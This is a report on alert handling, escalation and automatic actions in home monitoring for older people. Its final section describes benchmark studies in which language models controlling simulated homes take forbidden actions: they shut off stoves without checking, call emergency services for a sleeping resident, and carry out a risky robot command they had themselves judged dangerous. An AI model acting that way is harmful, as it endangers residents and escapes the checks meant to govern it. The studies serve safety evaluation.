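*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports a larger gain. The share of alarms that intensive care nurses answered effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after they received a manual.

Topçu and colleagues placed a laminated reminder card under each monitor in one Turkish unit and used three other units for comparison. After 15 days, mean response times in the first unit had fallen by 15% to 23%, depending on the type of alarm. For medium-priority alarms, they fell from 35.5 to 30.1 seconds. In the comparison units, the mean for these alarms was 56.5 seconds both before and after, with the same spread, and the number of repeated alarms was identical to two decimal places. Two separate days of observation would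 rarely match this closely, so the comparison deserves little weight.

#### Why the gains are uncertain

Most of these results come from comparing one period with an earlier one. Managers tend to act after a bad spell, and bad spells often end by themselves. Patients and staff also change, and nurses may respond faster because they know someone is watching. A provider can get better evidence by introducing a change in half its homes, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest over the same months.

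The studies also don't establish whether patients benefited. Ferreira and colleagues found that researchers had rarely measured patient outcomes, which matter because a unit can reduce its alarms by missing more emergencies.

### What carries over to homes

In the example service, with one real event per 100 days, a relative who responds for one resident receives about 18 false alerts and 3 real ones a year. At that rate, the relative would take about 20 months to receive 30 false alerts, while some Philadelphia nurses received more than 30 in two hours. Even a call centre covering all 1,000 homes would receive only about 4 false alerts every two hours on average, though alerts about late rising would cluster in the morning. The number of alerts is therefore unlikely to exhaust home responders unless the provider sets its thresholds very badly.

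Loss of trust is a more likely problem. At a predictive value of 14%, the first five alerts would all be false for almost half of families. If real events occur only once in 1,000 days, about three quarters of families would get about 18 false alerts and no real one in a year. In the laboratory, people learned how reliable the alarms were over 100 practice trials lasting minutes. It is much harder to predict how quickly a relative will lose trust when alerts come three weeks apart, and she may also forget what she agreed to do during the long gaps between them.

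Relatives have some advantages over nurses. They usually know the resident well, like the relative who answered an alert with "Late dinner!", and they respond to alerts about one person instead of several. But a nurse can look in on the resident, while a daughter at work may have only a text message and be unable to reach the resident by phone.

Other people also notice when a nurse ignores an alarm. Colleagues nearby can hear it, and the Swedish system recorded when someone confirmed it. A relative can mute her phone or turn off notifications without telling anyone, and the provider may still list her as the responder. The app should report whether she has opened each alert and, where the phone allows it, whether notifications are still on.

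| Lesson | Source of the evidence | Standing in home care |
|---|---|---|
| Most alerts need no action | Children's hospital; British pilot with 22 residents | Supported at home |
| Ringing the resident first makes false alerts easier to tolerate | British pilot | Some support, from users' opinions |
| People respond less when few alerts are true | Bliss and colleagues; Getty and colleagues | Inferred from the laboratory |
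| People ignore fewer alerts when they can check them | Manzey and colleagues | Inferred from the laboratory |
| Shared responsibility leaves alerts unanswered | Johansson and colleagues | Inferred from hospital interviews |
| Fewer measures and better limits speed up responses | Hospital before-and-after studies | Inferred, and uncertain even in hospitals |

Some of the inferred lessons are easy enough to adopt before they are proven. An alert can include the reason for it and the time and place of the last movement, so that the responder has something to check. Changes that can wait until the next day can go into a daily summary, so that the phone's alert sound is kept for matters that need an immediate call. Before the service starts, the provider can tell families that only about one alert in seven is likely to be real, and explain why the other six are still worth a call. Otherwise,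 families may take the first few false alerts as a sign that the system is broken.

The provider should also measure how long responders take, because it will not learn from complaints that someone has muted their phone. One relative's 21 alerts a year are too few to show a trend, but 1,000 homes produce about 1,700 alerts a month. The provider can group these by how many false alerts the responder has had since the last real one, and compare response times between the groups. It should look at the slowest tenth of responses as well as the median, since the median on the Philadelphia ward hid waits of almost an hour.

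## Getting from an alert to help

After the software sends an alert, the resident depends on a series of people to get help. *AI打开养老新世界* (林 and 乐, 2026) describes a case in Wuxi, China. At 1.10am on 16 February 2026, a radar monitor detected that an older woman, Mrs Li, had left her bed. An operator saw that nobody was near the monitor and rang her three times, but got no answer. At 1.15 the operator phoned her family, who set off for her home. They rang back at 1.26 to say that she had slipped in the living room and had grazes. The operator called an ambulance at 1.29 and phoned the family the next day to ask how she was.

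Her family reached her within 16 minutes because an operator was on duty and they could get there quickly. If they had lived two hours away, she would have waited until after three o'clock unless the operator had someone else to send. This single success story does not show how often the service works this well.

### Who acts, and by when

An escalation chain is an ordered list of responders with a time limit for each. The table shows one possible chain that the example service could use for a resident who has not got up by her usual time.

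| Time since alert | Who acts | What they do | When the next person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Call-centre operator | Rings the resident up to three times | No answer, or she sounds unwell |
| 10 minutes | Daughter with a key | Accepts the visit and gives an arrival time | No acceptance in 10 minutes, or she is too far away |
| 20 minutes | Neighbour with a key | Same | Same |
| 30 minutes | Paid mobile responder | Visits, using a key safe | Cannot arrive within 30 minutes |
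| 60 minutes | Operator | Calls the emergency services if nobody has seen or spoken to her | – |

This chain is too slow for a suspected fall, when the operator should contact the nearest key-holder while still trying to reach the resident.

The system should mark a responder's step complete only when she accepts the job, because she may not read a text message that reaches her phone. If three contacts each accept 70% of the time, and their availability is independent, all three will fail to accept 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). With 20 alerts a day left unresolved by the first phone call, that would happen about once every two days. It would probably happen more often in practice, since relatives tend to be unavailable at the same times, such as at night or on a family holiday.

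One named person should close each case, and the simplest choice is the operator who opened it. The operator should close it only after someone has seen or spoken to the resident or confirmed where she is, and a voicemail is not enough.

Recording how a case ended can also improve later alerts. A service in Guangzhou learns each household's usual water and electricity use. It once sent an alert because water had been running for two hours in the home of a 76-year-old who lived alone. Staff phoned and learned that the resident was staying with relatives, who went to the home and found a dripping tap. Empty homes cause false alerts here, as they do with Shanghai's water meters. According to 林 and 乐, staff send the result of every check back to the utility companies, which use it to train the software.

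Records of alerts need more detail than "real" or "false". If staff mark an alert "false" both when the resident was away and when the resident was at home and well, the software may learn to treat an unused tap as harmless. A separate category for absences would avoid this.

### A study of 48 low-income homes

*A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* (Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for every step in escalating an alert. The study monitored 48 people aged 54 to 94 in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, 46 of them for six months and two for four and five months. All had at least two chronic conditions and incomes at or below the federal poverty level, and 44 lived alone. The study excluded people with dementia, who would probably have found its emails and texts even harder to answer.

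Each home had six sensors. Rules compared the resident's recent behaviour with her own baseline and produced six types of alert, covering time spent at home, daytime rest, eating, bathing, restless nights and changes in sleep routine. One rule sent an alert if the resident had not used the door for 48 hours. The system merged some overlapping alerts and suppressed repeats of the same type for a week, but it still sent 4,719 alerts.

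The resident first received an email with a link to a short health survey. If she did not answer within an hour, the system sent her a text. It then emailed and texted a relative or friend she had chosen as her support person. If that failed too, a community health worker phoned her, in her own language where possible, and brought in a nurse if there was a health problem.

| Step | Alerts answered | Share of all alerts |
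|---|---|---|
| Email to resident | 74 | 1.57% |
| Text to resident | 368 | 7.79% |
| Email to support person | 112 | 2.37% |
| Text to support person | 246 | 5.21% |
| Health worker or nurse | 3,698 | 78.36% |

These figures add up to 4,498, which leaves 221 alerts unaccounted for. Fritz and colleagues also report that staff answered 221 alerts within an hour, but they include these in the 3,698. If these alerts should be separate from the 3,698, staff answered 83% of alerts and none went unanswered. Otherwise, 221 alerts had no recorded response.

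Staff made 1,060 contacts with residents, which led to 72 interventions. Most were modest, such as listening, reminding residents to drink enough, or advising them to take their medication as prescribed. Nurses suggested a same-day call to the resident's usual healthcare provider six times and recommended urgent care five times, or about one urgent recommendation per 430 alerts. No action was needed for 93% of alerts, so the predictive value was about 7%. The remaining 330 alerts were over four times the number of interventions, so some problems probably caused several alerts.

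The system delivered alerts only between 9am and 6pm from Monday to Friday. If a rule detected a change at 6.30pm on a Friday, the first email went out 62 and a half hours later. Apart from the 221 quick replies, staff took more than five hours to respond, so almost three days could pass before anyone phoned. Fritz and colleagues had told residents that the system was not for emergencies, and a provider that copied this process would have to tell its residents the same.

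Residents strongly preferred phone calls to automated messages. Many answered only numbers they recognised, and several saved the study's number so that they would not mistake its calls for a scam. An installer could save the call centre's number in the resident's phone on the first day. One resident asked the team to stop alerting her support person, saying "I don't want to alarm her!" Before the service starts, the provider should agree with the resident on the order in which people will be contacted.

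Suppressing repeats for a week reduced the number of alerts but could hide a worsening problem. A resident who slept badly on Monday and much worse on Thursday would trigger only one alert about restless nights, even if nobody had responded to it. A safer rule would suppress repeats only after someone has closed the first case, and would still send an alert if the change became much larger.

### The workload in 1,000 homes

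The 48 homes produced about 0.54 alerts per home per day. At that rate, the 1,000 homes in the example service would produce 540 a day. If each alert took ten minutes, staff would spend 90 hours a day on them, or 630 hours a week. The service would need 21 people, each spending 30 hours a week on alerts.

Delivering alerts only on weekdays would concentrate this work on Mondays. If changes occurred evenly through the week, about 1,400 alerts would go out at nine on Monday morning and another 200 during the day. Handling all 1,600 that day would take about 270 staff hours.

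Emails and texts would reduce the load a little. Residents and support persons together answered 17% of alerts, which would save about 15 staff hours a day across 1,000 homes. The other 83% would be delayed, which is acceptable for a change in bathing habits but not for an alert that might mean a fall.

Ten minutes per alert is an assumption, and the average may well be lower. The study's 1,060 contacts are equivalent to about 120 a day in 1,000 homes, which would take 20 hours at ten minutes each. The remaining time depends on how long staff spend on unanswered calls and on alerts they can close without speaking to anyone. A provider should time both in a small pilot before hiring a team.

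#### Fewer alerts in Hefei

The programme in Luyang District, Hefei, handles far fewer alerts. Its door sensors and smoke detectors produce about a dozen a day from over 600 homes, according to Xinhua. That is at most 20 a day per 1,000 homes, about one twenty-seventh of the American rate. At that rate, making a one-hour home visit for every alert would take at most 20 staff hours a day per 1,000 homes.

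The response has three tiers: family members, community workers and community officials. Relatives can often explain an absence, and community workers can visit. The third tier presumably makes the local administration responsible for cases the first two have not settled.

The low number of alerts makes it practical to follow up every one. But the 24-hour rule delays alerts, and the programme would miss a restless night, a skipped meal or a developing illness in someone who still opens the door to a carer. Xinhua does not report how many alerts concerned someone who needed help, so the benefits of the two programmes cannot be compared.

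A provider can use both approaches. Suppose fixed rules produce 20 urgent alerts a day in the example service, and staff spend ten minutes on each. All other changes go into a weekly summary for each home, and each summary takes five minutes to review. The total is about 107 staff hours a week instead of 630, but some changes will wait up to a week for attention.

Grading alerts by severity helps only if few of them get the top grade. *Results of the “GER-e-TEC” Experiment Involving the Use of an Automated Platform* (Zulfiqar, Vaudelle and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot that monitored 36 older patients in a Strasbourg hospital for an average of 22 days. The platform produced 1,611 alerts, or about two per patient per day. The paper reports averages of 16 low, 12 medium and 20 critical alerts per patient, so "critical" was the most common grade. The platform did not send alerts to the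 staff caring for the patients, so the pilot could not test whether staff would have coped with them.

### Call centres and the emergency services

QuietCare, a commercial system with five sensors per home, uses a call centre to handle alerts. The operator rings the resident first and then her family contacts, and in some cases calls an ambulance if nobody answers. Berridge, Chan and Choi (2019), in *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values*, interviewed 41 residents, relatives and staff in six subsidised housing blocks in an American city where QuietCare had been available for six years.

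The operator can call the emergency services as a last option when relatives are asleep or away, but a false alert then does much more harm. One Korean-speaking resident was out when a false alert brought a crew to her home, and they broke down her door. The building's superintendent told her she had to pay for the door. She did not speak enough English to argue, and she gave up the system. She was still upset when she described the incident two years later.

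With a key safe, responders could have entered without breaking the door. Before calling the emergency services, an operator can check the latest sensor signals. If the front door opened and no indoor sensor has fired since, the resident is probably out. But a door switch cannot show whether she was leaving or coming home, and she may have collapsed in the hall. The provider should agree in writing who pays for damage after a forced entry.

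Language was another problem because operators always began in English and connected an interpreter only after the resident had answered. They apparently did this because the interpreting line was slow to set up and cost money. One social worker taught Chinese-speaking residents to say "Chinese, Chinese, Chinese!" if they needed help, but a resident pointed out that people forget such instructions under stress. By contrast, Fritz and colleagues paid health workers an extra $3 an hour for each additional language they spoke.

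Korean and Chinese American residents gave up QuietCare at the highest rate. Social workers thought this was largely because the residents did not want false alerts to trouble their children, although the children had not complained. Some of these residents might have kept the system if alerts had gone to a neighbour or paid responder before their children.

### Location tags in a care home

A care home has staff on site day and night, but alerts can overwhelm them too. Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues studied three homes in north-west England for *Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia* (2017). One, given the pseudonym Conifer Gardens, had tried radio tags that reported where residents were. Staff had hoped the tags would give residents more freedom to move around.

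False alerts became unmanageable. Some residents took their tags off and walked away, so staff looked for them in the wrong place. Others went out with relatives while still wearing their tags, and staff feared that they had left alone. One resident became so used to her tag that she was anxious without it, so when she went out, staff had to remove its batteries or give her one that didn't work. The deputy manager concluded that using the system caused more problems than not having it.

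The radio technology may have worked as designed in all these cases, but the home had not found an easy way to tell the system about ordinary events such as a family outing. Before buying a system, a provider can list the visitors, appointments and trips in a typical week and decide who will record each one. Workarounds such as dud tags are dangerous because a resident who comes home and keeps the dud has no protection, and nobody receives a warning.

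Some staff avoided alerts by leaving their pagers without batteries, claiming that the pagers were broken, or ignoring them. All three homes sent bed alerts to the whole building. This made more staff aware of possible incidents, but managers worried that it encouraged complacency. A home can inform everyone and still make one named person on each shift responsible for accepting each alert.

### Alarms cut off by the digital phone switchover

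No one in the chain of responders can help if the alert never leaves the home. UK phone companies are replacing the copper telephone network, which many telecare devices depend on, with digital lines. Between August 2022 and December 2023, Virgin Media failed to properly identify and record which customers had telecare. It also disconnected known telecare customers who did not respond to its plans to move them to a digital line.

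Ofcom (2025), the UK communications regulator, fined Virgin Media £23.8 million. It found that the disconnections had put thousands of vulnerable customers at direct risk of harm because their devices could not reach the alarm monitoring centres. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into Virgin Media's compliance with rules relating to vulnerable consumers* (2023), the company was reasonably aware of the risks and broke its own policy on vulnerable customers.

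ISPreview, a telecoms news site, linked these risks to earlier reports that two vulnerable Virgin Media phone customers had died. In its summary of findings, Ofcom refers to potential harm but does not attribute any deaths to the disconnections. Virgin Media reported the incidents itself and paused the switchover in December 2023. It has since contacted 42,991 telecare customers and now keeps trying to reach people who do not respond instead of disconnecting them.

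Ofcom also found weaknesses at BT, where staff could make mistakes when they phoned customers to check whether they had telecare, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom secures telecare customer commitments from BT*. The risk remains, as about a million UK lines had still not moved to digital in November 2026, according to Euronews' *One million UK customers at risk as end of analogue phone line* (2026). The old network is due to close in 2027. Telecompaper's *UK telecoms minister calls on operators to ensure safe PSTN shutdown* (2026) reports that the minister wrote to phone companies asking for assurances about vulnerable people.

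Phone companies know when each line will switch to digital, and telecare providers know who has an alarm. If they don't compare lists, each may miss people the other could identify. The telecare provider should send a test alert from every home on the day its line switches. The new digital equipment can also fail, because it usually needs mains power and stops in a power cut unless it has a backup battery.

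### Telling a quiet home from a dead sensor

The Virgin Media disconnections are an example of silent failure. A monitoring centre that expected a test signal from every device each day could have noticed a disconnected line within a day. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Digital telecare commissioning guidelines* (2026) set requirements in England for resilience and access to performance data. A buyer could use that access to ask for a daily list of devices that have stopped reporting.

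A test signal is a short message that a sensor sends at fixed times, whether or not anyone has moved. The provider's server has to check for missing signals, because a hub that has lost power cannot report its own failure.

| What the server receives | Likely explanation | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Test signals from every sensor, but no movement | Resident is out, asleep or in trouble | Treat as an alert about the resident |
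| No test signals from one sensor | Flat battery, damage or weak radio link | Send a technician |
| Nothing from the hub or any sensor | Power cut, internet fault or unplugged hub | Ring the resident, then check the connection |
| Test signals from a sensor, but no movement in a room she must have used | Sensor has fallen, moved or lost its view | Ask someone to walk past it |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to detect. A motion sensor that has fallen behind a sofa can send normal test signals for months, because these only show that its battery and radio work. To detect this, the software can check for impossible routes, such as a resident appearing in the bathroom without triggering the hall sensor on the only way there.

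The provider must also decide how many missing signals count as a fault. With 6,000 sensors sending one signal an hour, the example service should receive 144,000 a day. If radio interference loses 2% of them at random, reporting every missing signal would produce 2,880 false fault messages a day. Waiting for three missing signals in a row would reduce this to about one, and the service would still detect a dead sensor within three hours.

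In some homes, signal losses have a consistent cause. Fritz and colleagues found that brick-and-steel walls in older buildings interfered with connections. Even under the three-signal rule, a sensor that lost 30% of its signals would produce a false fault message about every two days. The provider should therefore measure signal strength at installation and move any sensor with a weak connection.

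Remote battery readings prevent failures and also reduce visits. Riverbourne's six-monthly checks would take 2,000 visits a year across 1,000 homes. If batteries last two years and sensors report their charge, staff could replace all six of a home's batteries in one visit every two years, which would take 500 visits a year.

Fault messages should go to a named person, with a deputy for holidays, in a separate queue from alerts about residents. If each sensor fails once every three years, the example service will have five or six faults a day. The named person should have a deadline for each repair and keep the fault open until a responder has accepted a test alert sent from that sensor.

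The provider should tell the resident and her responders which alerts have stopped working, because they may otherwise assume that no alert means all is well. A note may be enough for a faulty kitchen sensor, but if the hub is down, someone should phone or visit her every day until it works again.

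## Deciding what the system may do by itself

A false alert leads to an unnecessary phone call, but a false action, such as cutting off the cooker or calling an ambulance, interferes directly with a resident who may be making lunch or asleep. Such physical and external actions are called actuation. If the example service took one after every alert, it would act in about 58 homes a day, including 50 where nothing was wrong.

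The rule for weighing alerts also applies to automatic actions. At a predictive value of 14%, 86% of automatic actions would be mistaken, so acting is worthwhile only if a correct action prevents more than six times as much harm as a mistaken one causes (86/14). The harm prevented includes only what a person would have been too slow to stop. If an operator can resolve the problem in ten minutes, acting automatically saves ten minutes, which could prevent a kitchen fire but makes little difference to a resident who has missed lunch.

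### Prompts, lights and heating

Spoken prompts are among the mildest actions a system can take. If the speaker fails to remind a resident to drink, a carer can usually make up for it later in the day. A needless daytime prompt is a nuisance, but at night it could frighten someone with dementia or cause her to get up in the dark. This risk is inferred from how prompts work. A provider can largely avoid it by limiting prompts to waking hours.

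Switching lights on automatically is safer than switching them off. According to *Off-the-Shelf AAL* (2026), which follows one household for over ten years, a motion sensor can switch on all the lights a person needs when the software predicts that they will walk through several rooms. A wrong prediction wastes electricity and may disturb someone's sleep. But motion sensors cannot detect a person who is sitting still, so software that switches lights off could leave that person to cross a dark room. Residents should be able to use the ordinary wall switch whatever the software does.

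The software can have more freedom to turn heating up than to turn it down, within fixed upper and lower limits. Unnecessary heating costs money and may make a room stuffy, but a frail person can become dangerously cold if the heating stays off overnight.

### Cookers, water, locks and medicines

There is a good case for letting the system cut the power to a cooker automatically, because a fire can start before an operator reaches the resident. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a home using published measurements of how pans heat and pipes leak. In one task, an unattended pan caught fire 170 seconds after the smoke alarm sounded, and it then kept burning even with the burner off. An operator could easily use up those 170 seconds by ringing the resident three times.

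Wrongly cutting the cooker's power once does little harm beyond spoiling a meal, but a resident whose cooker keeps switching off may stop cooking. She or a visitor should be able to restore the power with a button beside the cooker. The software should never restore it remotely, because a burner left on could start heating again under an empty pan.

Water leaks are also urgent. The burst hose in the simulation released 40 litres a minute, or 400 litres during a ten-minute wait for an operator. Closing the main valve by mistake leaves the resident without tap water and, after one flush, without a working toilet. A leak sensor also gets wet when someone spills a watering can, but no water flows through the meter, so the rule should require both a wet sensor and flow through the meter. The dripping tap in Guangzhou was a good candidate for automatic shut-off because the resident was away, although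 relatives closed it by hand.

Locks are much harder to justify. A resident with dementia who goes out on a winter night could die, but a locked door could trap her in a fire. A lock that keeps her in is a form of restraint and carries legal duties, even if the provider installed it for her safety. Serban and colleagues' rule for night-time exits raised about 30 alerts for routine outings. They did not lock any doors, but a lock controlled by the same rule could have shut people in each time. An alert when the door opens gives a responder the chance to follow the resident and leaves her able to get out.

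A medicine dispenser can do harm by releasing a dose or by withholding one. Nobody can take back a swallowed tablet, while a late dose is harmless for some medicines and serious for others. The dispenser should follow the prescribed schedule rather than the learned baseline. If a resident usually takes her morning tablets at 11 instead of 8, software that adopts 11 as normal could leave too short a gap before the next dose. This danger is inferred. A pharmacist or nurse should decide what happens after a missed dose.

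### Automatic calls to the emergency services

The best-documented cases of automatic action going wrong come from phones and watches. Apple's Crash Detection calls the emergency services if it detects a severe car crash and the user does not respond within 20 seconds, according to MacRumors (2023). It sometimes mistook a skier's fall for a crash. The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* reports that the emergency centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 111 automatic crash notifications in November, 338 in December and 524 in January. Two call-takers looked into every one. The centre's interim director told the *New York Times* that it had 185 false calls in one January week, twice its normal number of calls from all causes, according to Entrepreneur.

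Apple had already released a software fix in November 2022, but MacRumors (2022) reported that the problem continued. The later rise may be partly due to more people skiing. Summit County received 524 calls in a month, an average of 17 a day. The example service, with only 1,000 homes, would make 50 false calls a day if it rang an ambulance for every alert.

The reliability of an emergency call depends heavily on what triggers it. UK cars have a system called eCall, which rings 999 when it is triggered by a serious crash, often through an airbag, or when someone presses a button. RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) reports that about a third of automatic calls in 2024 were false, compared with about three quarters of calls made by hand. A resident starting the day late is much weaker evidence of an emergency than a specific physical event like an airbag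 going off, so a provider should not expect an ambulance call based on it to be as reliable.

Results were worse in Augsburg, Germany, where more than 75% of about 350 eCall reports in one year were false, according to Euro Security's *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes* (2025).

Alarms designed for older people need human screening too. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* covers 216 people in the Czech Republic whose devices sent 4,409 alarms to a monitoring centre. The centre needed to intervene in 732 cases (16.6%), and 55.3% of the alarms were accidental. Most alarms came from buttons, and 300 came from automatic fall detection. If every alarm had gone straight to an ambulance service, the service would have received 3,677 calls that needed no intervention.

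*A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* tested automatic detection on real falls. Twenty-three people with a raised risk of falling carried phones for a combined 2,070 days. The phones detected 27 of their 37 falls and raised an average of one false alarm per person every 46 days. That rate is low for one person, but 1,000 such people would produce about 22 false alarms a day. Real falls caused 37.5% of the alarms, and the share was that high because the participants fell often, about once every eight weeks. If residents fell once a year and the detector worked equally well, only about 8% of its alarms would be real.

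#### Checking before calling

Software can first ask the resident whether she is all right, as the Anchor and BT system did. Suppose 80% of residents who need help and 20% of those who are well don't answer. About 6 of the example service's 8 correct alerts would go unanswered, and so would 10 of its 50 false ones. The predictive value among unanswered alerts would rise to 39%, and an operator would have 16 cases a day to check instead of 58.

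Most of those 16 residents would still be well, so silence alone does not justify sending an ambulance. In Summit County, many device owners never responded when the emergency centre rang back. In Olsberg, Germany, a lost phone sent an accident alert, and the owner did not answer. heise's *eCall system* reports that the control centre sent all its rescue services, who searched intensively and found nobody. An operator who can see the latest sensor signals and send a neighbour has better ways to find out whether a resident needs help.

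The argument for an automatic call is stronger when a few minutes can decide whether someone lives. Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* (2025) reports that in early 2025 American regulators approved a Google watch feature that calls for help if it detects that the wearer's pulse has stopped. Even then, the provider should know what the resident wants. Some Chinese- and Korean-born residents told Berridge and colleagues that they did not want to prolong a severely impaired life, saying, for example, "When the time comes, I am ready." An automatic call could lead to treatment that a resident has already refused, unless the ambulance crew can find her recorded wishes.

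A person should always decide whether to force entry. A mistaken entry can leave a resident with a broken door and lasting distress, as it did for one QuietCare user. But someone lying on the floor can die while responders wait. A remotely controlled lock avoids the damage, but software that opened it after every unanswered alert could leave the home open to anyone. The operator should unlock the door only when a named responder is there.

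### Heating limits that do not depend on the model

In January 2016, Nest thermostats, which learn a household's routine, failed in many American homes. A faulty software update from December had drained their batteries, as Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016) explains. A *New York Times* writer had set the heating to 70°F (21°C) overnight, but woke at 4am to find the baby's room at 64°F (18°C) and the thermostat off, according to NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*. Another user, quoted by Green Building Advisor, woke to a house at 60°F (16°C) and "no way to turn the thermostat up manually". That user called customer service four times and spent over two hours on hold.

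IBTimes UK's *Nest not working* reports that Nest later claimed an update had solved the problem for 99.5% of affected owners. If a fix worked in 99.5% of the example service's homes, 5 homes could still be cold. The reports are about ordinary households, so the danger to frail residents is inferred, but a resident with dementia would probably find it harder than these owners did to restart the device or wait on hold.

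The learning was not at fault in this case, but it can create other dangers. A thermostat like the Nest turns the heating down to save money when it infers that everyone is out. A resident lying motionless on the bathroom floor can produce the same sensor record as an empty home, so the software might cool the house when she most needs warmth. Software that learns from her settings can also adapt to hardship. If she gradually lowers the heating to 15°C to save money, it will come to treat 15°C as normal.

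A minimum temperature should therefore be a hard limit that the learned model cannot change. The manufacturer tado° warns on its page *Brits Keep the Coolest Homes on the Continent* that temperatures below 18°C may not be suitable for older adults. A clinician should decide the right limit for a particular resident.

A simple mechanical thermostat, set to the minimum temperature and wired in parallel with the smart one, is safer than a minimum set in the smart thermostat's software. The software minimum would not have helped in 2016, because the whole device lost power. With parallel wiring, either thermostat can turn on the boiler, so the smart one can heat the home above the minimum but cannot stop the mechanical one from maintaining it. A power cut may still disable the boiler, so the home also needs a battery-powered temperature alarm that alerts a responder.

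Engineers call this part of the work functional safety, meaning protection that depends on equipment responding correctly to danger. The general international standard for electronic systems is IEC 61508. For a protective function needed no more than once a year, the standard's lowest grade requires it to fail less than one time in ten. A detector with the example service's 80% sensitivity fails two times in ten, so it would not qualify even if its hardware never broke.

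More specific standards include ISO 13482 for personal care robots and EN 50615 for devices that prevent or suppress fires on electric hobs. A buyer should ask which standard each protective device meets and whether the certificate covers the whole chain from sensor to switch, because the learned model that controls a certified cut-off switch may be less safe than the switch itself.

### Actions that change the baseline

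A system that acts on a resident also changes the behaviour it learns from. In *HalleyAssist*, Forkan, Branch and colleagues describe a system they installed in four older people's homes for six weeks. It has automatic lights, gives spoken reminders to drink and take medication, and continuously updates its baseline. Their example of a warning sign is a resident who usually visits the kitchen ten times a day but one day goes only twice.

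Suppose that resident becomes unwell and makes only four visits on her own, while reminders to drink prompt six more. The total is still ten, so a reference baseline would miss the change just as a rolling one would. If the speaker then breaks, the count drops to four at once, and staff may mistake a decline of several months for a sudden illness.

Waking a resident has the same effect on late rising. If the software speaks to her whenever the bedroom is quiet at 8.00, she may get up at about 8.05 even when she is ill, and an alert set for 8.30 will rarely go off.

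Automated heating can steadily shift a resident's routine in one direction. Suppose the software warms the bedroom in time for when the resident usually gets up, and the warmth gets her up ten minutes earlier. If the software relearns her rising time every week and moves the heating to match, she could be getting up an hour earlier after six weeks. This example is inferred from how such systems work. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes the general problem of software acting on its surroundings and then reasoning from the changed result.

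The remedy starts with recording every action the system takes and when. The service can then count prompted and unprompted kitchen visits separately and use only the unprompted ones to look for decline. A rise in the number of prompts can also be a sign of decline. If the resident needed waking on 2 mornings in March and 20 in June, her health needs checking even though she got up by 8.05 every day.

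If a prompt can safely be skipped, the provider can also turn it off one day a week, with the resident's agreement, to see what she does without it. It should not do this with medication prompts. The reference baseline should date from before the first automatic action, and the provider should treat each new automatic action like any other change in the household.

### Language models that control a home

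Some newer home assistants use language models to choose actions. ElMallah and colleagues tested six models in their simulated home, where each model could use a robot, cameras and networked devices. They ran each model twice on 20 tasks. The same smoke alarm could mean an overheating pan, a fire, ordinary cooking or a faulty sensor. The best model, Astra, passed 12 of the 20 tasks in each run.

The models failed 122 of the 240 attempts. In 42 of the failures they took a forbidden action, and in 16 they missed a required one. Astra, Gemini and Luna together gave 40 commands to shut off the stove or water after hazard alarms, and gave 39 of them before looking at any image. The other three models always looked at an image first and typically acted about 17 to 25 seconds after the alarm. They had enough time to do this because the pan took 170 seconds to catch fire.

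Looking first did not ensure a good decision. Sonnet still shut something off in 5 of the 8 cases where the alarm was harmless or faulty, and Qwen did in 6. Gemma did so only once, but it made only 1 of 20 required emergency calls and never shut off the real leak.

The benchmark treats interrupting a meal and failing to respond to a fire as equal failures, but a care provider would not. Shutting off a stove quickly may be sensible when nobody knows what caused the alarm. The emergency calls are more worrying. When the researchers removed the images but kept the software's list of people and postures, Astra called the emergency services for a resident who was asleep in bed.

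Good results in one home did not carry over to others either. Gemma left the resident's cooking alone in both of its standard runs in the main test house, but it switched off the stove during ordinary cooking in seven of eight other simulated homes. A demonstration in a supplier's show flat is therefore poor evidence of how the software will behave in a resident's kitchen.

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, found that models often recognise a danger when asked about it but still follow the dangerous instruction when controlling a robot. They tested 12 models in 91 simulated household scenes where following the instruction would cause harm. When asked directly, ten models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky. When the same models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra, for example, said that closing a microwave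 door near a cat was risky, but hit the cat with the door when told to close it.

A separate risk check before each command might catch some of these errors, but it could also block many useful actions. *SmartBench* (2026) tested 13 models on records from home devices, and most performed poorly. ElMallah and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best combined score for sensitivity and predictive value, still flagged 78% of normal records as abnormal. That model is now old, so newer ones may do better.

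Fixed checks are more dependable for simple errors. *SafeToolBench* (2025) gives the example of a model that failed to identify any risk in setting an air conditioner to 0 degrees overnight. Ordinary code can reject any temperature outside an approved range, whatever reason the model gives. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) concludes that safe control depends on a validator of this kind and a register of devices, as well as the model. Neither the validator nor the register would stop a permitted command at the wrong moment, such as turning off the stove during lunch. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) connected no critical devices to its model and let the user withdraw the model's access instantly.

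These tests give a provider reason to let a language model suggest actions while fixed rules or a person decide whether to carry them out. None of the tests involved frail residents in real homes, so their failure rates do not predict accidents in care.

### Granting permission for each action

A provider can decide on each action separately, starting with whether the resident could reverse it in practice. A tripped cooker switch takes a second to reset, but a resident who cannot understand or reach the button has no cooker until somebody visits.

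The provider then compares the time before serious harm with the time a responder needs. An overheating pan allows under three minutes, while a cooling house usually allows hours. If a person can respond in time, the software should alert that person instead of acting.

The resident also needs a way to cancel the action, preferably a physical control that works without a phone. A 20-second countdown offers little protection to someone who is deaf, slow to stand or confused by the message. The installer should watch the resident use the control, and if she cannot use it reliably, the provider should assume that she has no override.

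An engineer should unplug the hub, disconnect the internet and stop the model, one at a time, and record what each device does. Each time, every device should go into the least dangerous state available to it. *Off-the-Shelf AAL* describes a system that runs entirely in the home, so its lights can keep working when the internet fails.

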